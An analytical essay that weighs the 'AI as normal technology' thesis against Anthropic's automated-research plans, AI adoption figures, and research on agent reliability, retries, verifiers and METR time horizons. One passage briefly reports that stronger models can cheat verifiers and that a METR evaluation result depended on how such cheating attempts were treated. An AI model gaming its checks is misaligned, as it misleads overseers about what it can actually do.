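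Anthropic's safety policy has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met if the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than double. METR calculated 1.97 times from the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already met the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

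Then, on 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions of the filing and found that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. He objects that the public cannot see the forecasts. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that AI research has become twice as fast, but much stronger evidence of what Anthropic is trying to build, because in it the company formally states where it expects its own work to lead.

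A firm that only wanted better software would also want its research to go faster. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI. Anthropic has called for the whole industry to slow down and, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, will not do so alone. It is hard to say that Anthropic has given up on creating gods when it sees this danger and still makes the same development the centre of its business plan.

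### Both aims, or one paying for the other?

Mowshowitz was right to deny that the companies changed their aim. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies most important to that claim, did not. The remaining question is whether they pursue products and AGI side by side or sell products in order to reach AGI.

The financial evidence gives some support to both views. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which revenue pays for more computing power. By his count in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. When Anthropic raised money in 2026, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in an announcement published by the investor GIC that the funds would help the company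 meet demand and "stay at the research frontier".

One could tell the two apart by watching what a company gives up when its product and research goals conflict. GPT-5 suggests that OpenAI sometimes puts the product first. These goals conflict less often at Anthropic because its researchers use its best-selling kind of product, a coding agent, to build the next model. Improving the agent for customers speeds up the research, which in turn improves the agent.

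Narayanan and Kapoor's essay rested on the assumption that commercial pressure would turn the companies into ordinary firms. But if Anthropic is right that a company without self-improving AI will lose its customers to one that has it, the same pressure pushes companies towards AGI.

Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued in 2025 that the companies' conduct contradicted what they said. He asked why researchers who believed AGI was a few years away would leave one laboratory for a better offer from another, and why a company about to build it would spend its time on products designed to hold people's attention. The second question is the better one, because a researcher who changes AGI laboratories has not given up on AGI and may think the new employer will get there first. Products built to hold attention suggest that executives expect to need ordinary revenue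 for years. That is more reason to doubt the companies' predicted dates than their aim, since a company can want AGI badly and still think it is a decade off.

The computer scientist Cal Newport made a different complaint in 2026. In *Who Asked For This?*, he argued that AI companies should shape the technology into useful products before they subject billions of people to announcements about how everything will change. Most people, he wrote, don't care which model won on a coding benchmark. They want to hear from AI companies when there is something that will noticeably improve their lives. Narayanan and Kapoor had welcomed a similar shift to products in 2024, but Newport was still asking for it two years later. He understates how many people have already found a use for the products, but he is right about the announcements, which would have faded if the shift had happened.

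### Adoption so far

Whether the essay's forecast of a decade or more is holding up depends on whom one counts.

Individuals adopted AI quickly. Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The research firm Emarketer expected 36.6% of US internet users to use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. More than 60% of American AI users said they used it for work. These figures don't distinguish people who ask a chatbot to improve an email from people who give it half a day's work.

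Organisations are spending far more on AI than they were. Sacra found in the filing that more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000. The growth in revenue is hard to reconcile with the essay's opening complaint about poor returns, and a reader who took the essay to mean that businesses wouldn't spend heavily on AI until the 2030s would have been wrong.

Many organisations that pay for AI have not reorganised around it. In a survey published by the consultancy McKinsey in November 2025, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but nearly two thirds had not begun to extend it across the whole. That fits the essay's forecast, although the survey predates most of the growth in Anthropic's sales. Anthropic itself is the clearest example of an organisation that has changed how it works, but it has the best models,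 staff who understand them and no need to persuade a sceptical purchasing department. The forecast was about organisations such as insurers and hospitals, which have none of these advantages.

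## Is reliability a separate problem from capability?

The essay's case for slow adoption rests partly on a distinction between capability and reliability. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call the two "somewhat orthogonal". Capability is whether a system can perform a task at all, and developers usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is whether the system performs the task correctly every time. A system that succeeds 90% of the time is capable but unreliable, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the techniques that got it to 90% are unlikely to get it to 100%.

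Narayanan and Kapoor reason that perfect accuracy is hard to reach for a system that learns statistically from examples. This does little harm in ad targeting or weather forecasting, where the system only has to beat the method it replaces. But people expect a consumer product to behave like ordinary software, so the essay's AI travel agent, which is right nine times in ten, fails as a product. Developers were slow to see this because they were used to working around a chatbot's errors. The essay leaves open whether anyone could build a deterministic system out of random components. A reader from Microsoft recommended constrained decoding, which blocks any output that would break a format set by the developer. This can guarantee that a booking contains a valid airport code, but not that the code is for the right airport.

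The 90% example suggests only that getting from 90% to 100% may be harder than getting to 90%. It doesn't by itself show that reliability is a separate problem from capability, because 90% and 100% are points on the same scale.

### Cheaper models and more attempts

The essay's argument about cost is relevant to that last stretch. It reported that the price of a given level of capability had fallen more than 100-fold in 18 months. OpenAI had charged $20 for a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from a version of GPT-3.5, and by August 2024 it charged 15 cents for the more powerful GPT-4o mini. Narayanan and Kapoor still expected cost to matter for a time, because developers can spend the savings on more attempts at each task. LLMs answer partly at random, so trying tens or even millions of times improves the chance of a right answer.

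Mowshowitz dismissed the worry about cost but conceded that including a customer's entire history in every request could still get expensive, a problem he expected to last another 18 months. On reliability, he saw no reason a developer couldn't get "as many 9s as you want to pay for" on well-defined tasks (99.9% is three nines).

But that is close to the essay's explanation of why cost matters. Both sides thought that spending more could improve accuracy, and Mowshowitz was more confident that it would continue to do so.

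He also objected that people judge AI as if it were a deterministic program, when the alternative, human intelligence, is unreliable outside narrow contexts. A commenter replied that humans are very reliable, and that reliability matters much more in many fields than technology enthusiasts had thought. The commenter is surely right about the travel agent, since a human assistant who booked the wrong city one time in ten would soon be fired. The commenter still expected scaling to solve the problem by the 2030s or 2040s, which combines Mowshowitz's remedy with something like Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable.

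A developer could buy about 130 attempts with GPT-4o mini for the price of one with that version of GPT-3.5. Whether the extra attempts help depends on how the model fails and who checks its answers.

### What retrying can and cannot fix

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task only 35% of the time. Suppose it can try each step up to three times, with a perfect verifier that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. If the tries are independent, all three fail only once in a thousand, so each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole task 99% of the time. The agent needs about 1.11 tries per step on average, so going from 35% to 99% takes about 11% more tries, plus the checking. This large improvement for little extra work is what Mowshowitz had in mind.

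Retrying helps less if the attempts are not independent. An agent that always fails on the same 10% of tasks stays at 90% however often it retries. Real agents fall between these two cases. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying with a perfect verifier would raise its success rate on these tasks to about two thirds. More attempts might raise it slightly further, since METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all six more often than not.

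Most verifiers also make mistakes. Let p be the chance that one try is right, and suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. Each try then produces an accepted right answer with probability p and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is p/(p + (1 − p)f), regardless of the number of tries. With p at 0.9 and f at 0.2, that share is 97.8%. To raise it to 99.9%, the verifier would have to reject more than 99% of the wrong answers. On a harder task, where p is only 0.3, the share with the original verifier is 68%.

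Narayanan and Kapoor's group had already studied the cost of retrying when the essay appeared. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), the paper behind the essay's remarks on retries, introduced three simple agents to compare with more elaborate ones. It argued that researchers should report accuracy and cost together, because otherwise they could top a leaderboard just by building an extremely expensive agent.

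Three months after the essay, the group studied the limits of retrying in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). They had models write at least 200 solutions to each of a set of short programming problems. They used the problems' original tests as the verifier and a much more thorough set of hidden tests to check whether the accepted solutions worked. Weaker models more often wrote code that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. In many cases, no number of retries would have let a weaker model match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

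Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one that was accepted. Even if computing were free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and more of the accepted answers to hard problems are wrong. When the penalty for a faulty solution was larger than the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

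This supports the essay's doubt that repeating a method would turn 90% into 100%. But it fits poorly with calling reliability "orthogonal" to capability, because accepted answers from the more capable models also deserved more trust. A developer who wanted dependable code would have done better to use a stronger model than to keep retrying a weak one, and Mowshowitz expected stronger models to come.

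Some fields have a nearly perfect verifier. A program that checks formal proofs does not accept a wrong one, so a mathematician can let a model retry until the budget runs out. Mowshowitz's restriction to well-defined tasks covers cases like this. But when an agent books a holiday, often only the customer knows whether the booking is right, and the agent can't freely retry after it has paid. Stronger models can also cheat the verifier. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated attempts to cheat.

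### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

The Princeton group later gave "orthogonal" a more precise meaning. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) took ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They divided reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limited damage when something goes wrong.

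Their score for consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64. One that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth scores 1, although its average accuracy is the same. A company can find out which tasks the consistent agent fails and give them to a person, but it can't know when the inconsistent agent will fail. However, retrying would help only the inconsistent agent.

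Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and other general assistance, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail, and asked the models how confident they were in their answers.

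Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Models often failed to repeat a success, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most handled broken tools well, but several lost accuracy on GAIA when the researchers reworded a question. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately but, on GAIA, were no better at identifying which answers were wrong. Cotra had suspected in 2025 that agents would quickly become reliable once they could notice their own errors. On this evidence, they still could not do so dependably on open-ended tasks.

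The safety results support Mowshowitz. The newest models broke far fewer of τ-bench's rules than earlier ones, and each company's most capable model followed them best. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation, which is a problem for companies that want to sell AI travel agents.

The study is the best evidence for the essay's distinction, but it covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each. Rabanser and colleagues also designed their measures to separate reliability from accuracy, so an agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent. A traveller cares about getting the right ticket, which the newer models were better at.

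Rabanser and colleagues addressed the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They accepted that a perfectly accurate model is automatically consistent, but thought current models were too far from perfect accuracy for this to matter. A later model has come close to it on some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of an ordinary computer, it scored 72.6%, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

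These scores are evidence against a general rule that AI gets stuck at 90%, but they don't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor's sentence, which was about the techniques of 2024. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success, has since driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It works best where a computer can check the answer, so verifiers are useful for training as well as for retrying.

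### How far reliability lags behind

An agent must become more reliable at short tasks to complete long ones. To get through ten steps half the time, it must get each step right 93% of the time, and for a hundred steps it needs 99.3%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, attributes the growth in task length mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. That finding is the strongest evidence against treating capability and reliability as separate.

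A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. The best earlier horizons were 1 hour 50 minutes and 20 minutes, so both had grown by about a quarter. METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar and expects the same at higher success rates. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

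In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In this model, the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counted in human working time, and one failure ruins the task. Its chance of success therefore halves each time the task lengthens by the agent's 50% horizon, as in radioactive decay. If that horizon is h, the horizon at success rate p is h × log₂(1/p).

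| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | With a 50% horizon of 2 h 17 min |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 44 min |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 21 min |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 2 min |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 12 seconds |

GPT-5's 80% horizon was shorter than the 44 minutes the model predicts. GPT-5 consistently succeeded at some tasks and consistently failed at others, which suggests that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It therefore failed some short tasks too. Extending METR's type of curve through GPT-5's two horizons gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, but this figure is too far outside the data to be reliable.

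Ord's model also gives an estimate of the delay. If the 99% horizon is a seventieth of the 50% horizon and both double every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier trend, models will go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99% of the time in about two years. Each further nine of reliability takes another 13 months. With METR's seven-month doubling time for the years since 2019, the wait for 99% is about three and a half years. Mowshowitz can fairly reply that better models would then bring reliability without any separate breakthrough. But two or three years is a long time for a company that has just seen an impressive demonstration and wants to sell the product.

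The estimate depends on the 50% and 80% horizons continuing to rise together. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the two had recently diverged, possibly because of noise in the 50% figures. The noise is considerable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and did not take the exact number literally.

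Statisticians have also found problems with the shorter tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in that range, so a small change in its success rate could move the horizon a long way. The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

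METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, up from two minutes for GPT-5. Many useful errands take less than 35 minutes, but METR's tasks are mostly programming, with clear instructions and automatic marking.

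### Work without an answer key

AI performs worse on less tidy tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons he estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

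That is a serious challenge to anyone who infers from benchmark scores that an agent will work dependably. However, the comparison probably exaggerates the gap because some real requests are impossible, an objection Naam himself discusses. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80% of them.

Epoch AI tested six models on work its own staff do. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmarks. The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that benchmark scores are a poor guide to useful products. It is weaker evidence about reliability in their sense, because a model can miss that standard either by lacking an ability or by using it inconsistently.

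METR's November update included similar work. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Letting the models make more attempts would help little on these tasks, because only an expert can check the output, and an expert's time costs far more than the model's.

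An imperfect agent can still be a good product if someone would check its work anyway. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants became popular before they were reliable. A programmer reviews the code, so a bad suggestion is usually just a nuisance. An agent that issues refunds by itself has nobody to catch its mistakes, so a 90% success rate may be unacceptable even though it would be enough for a useful assistant.
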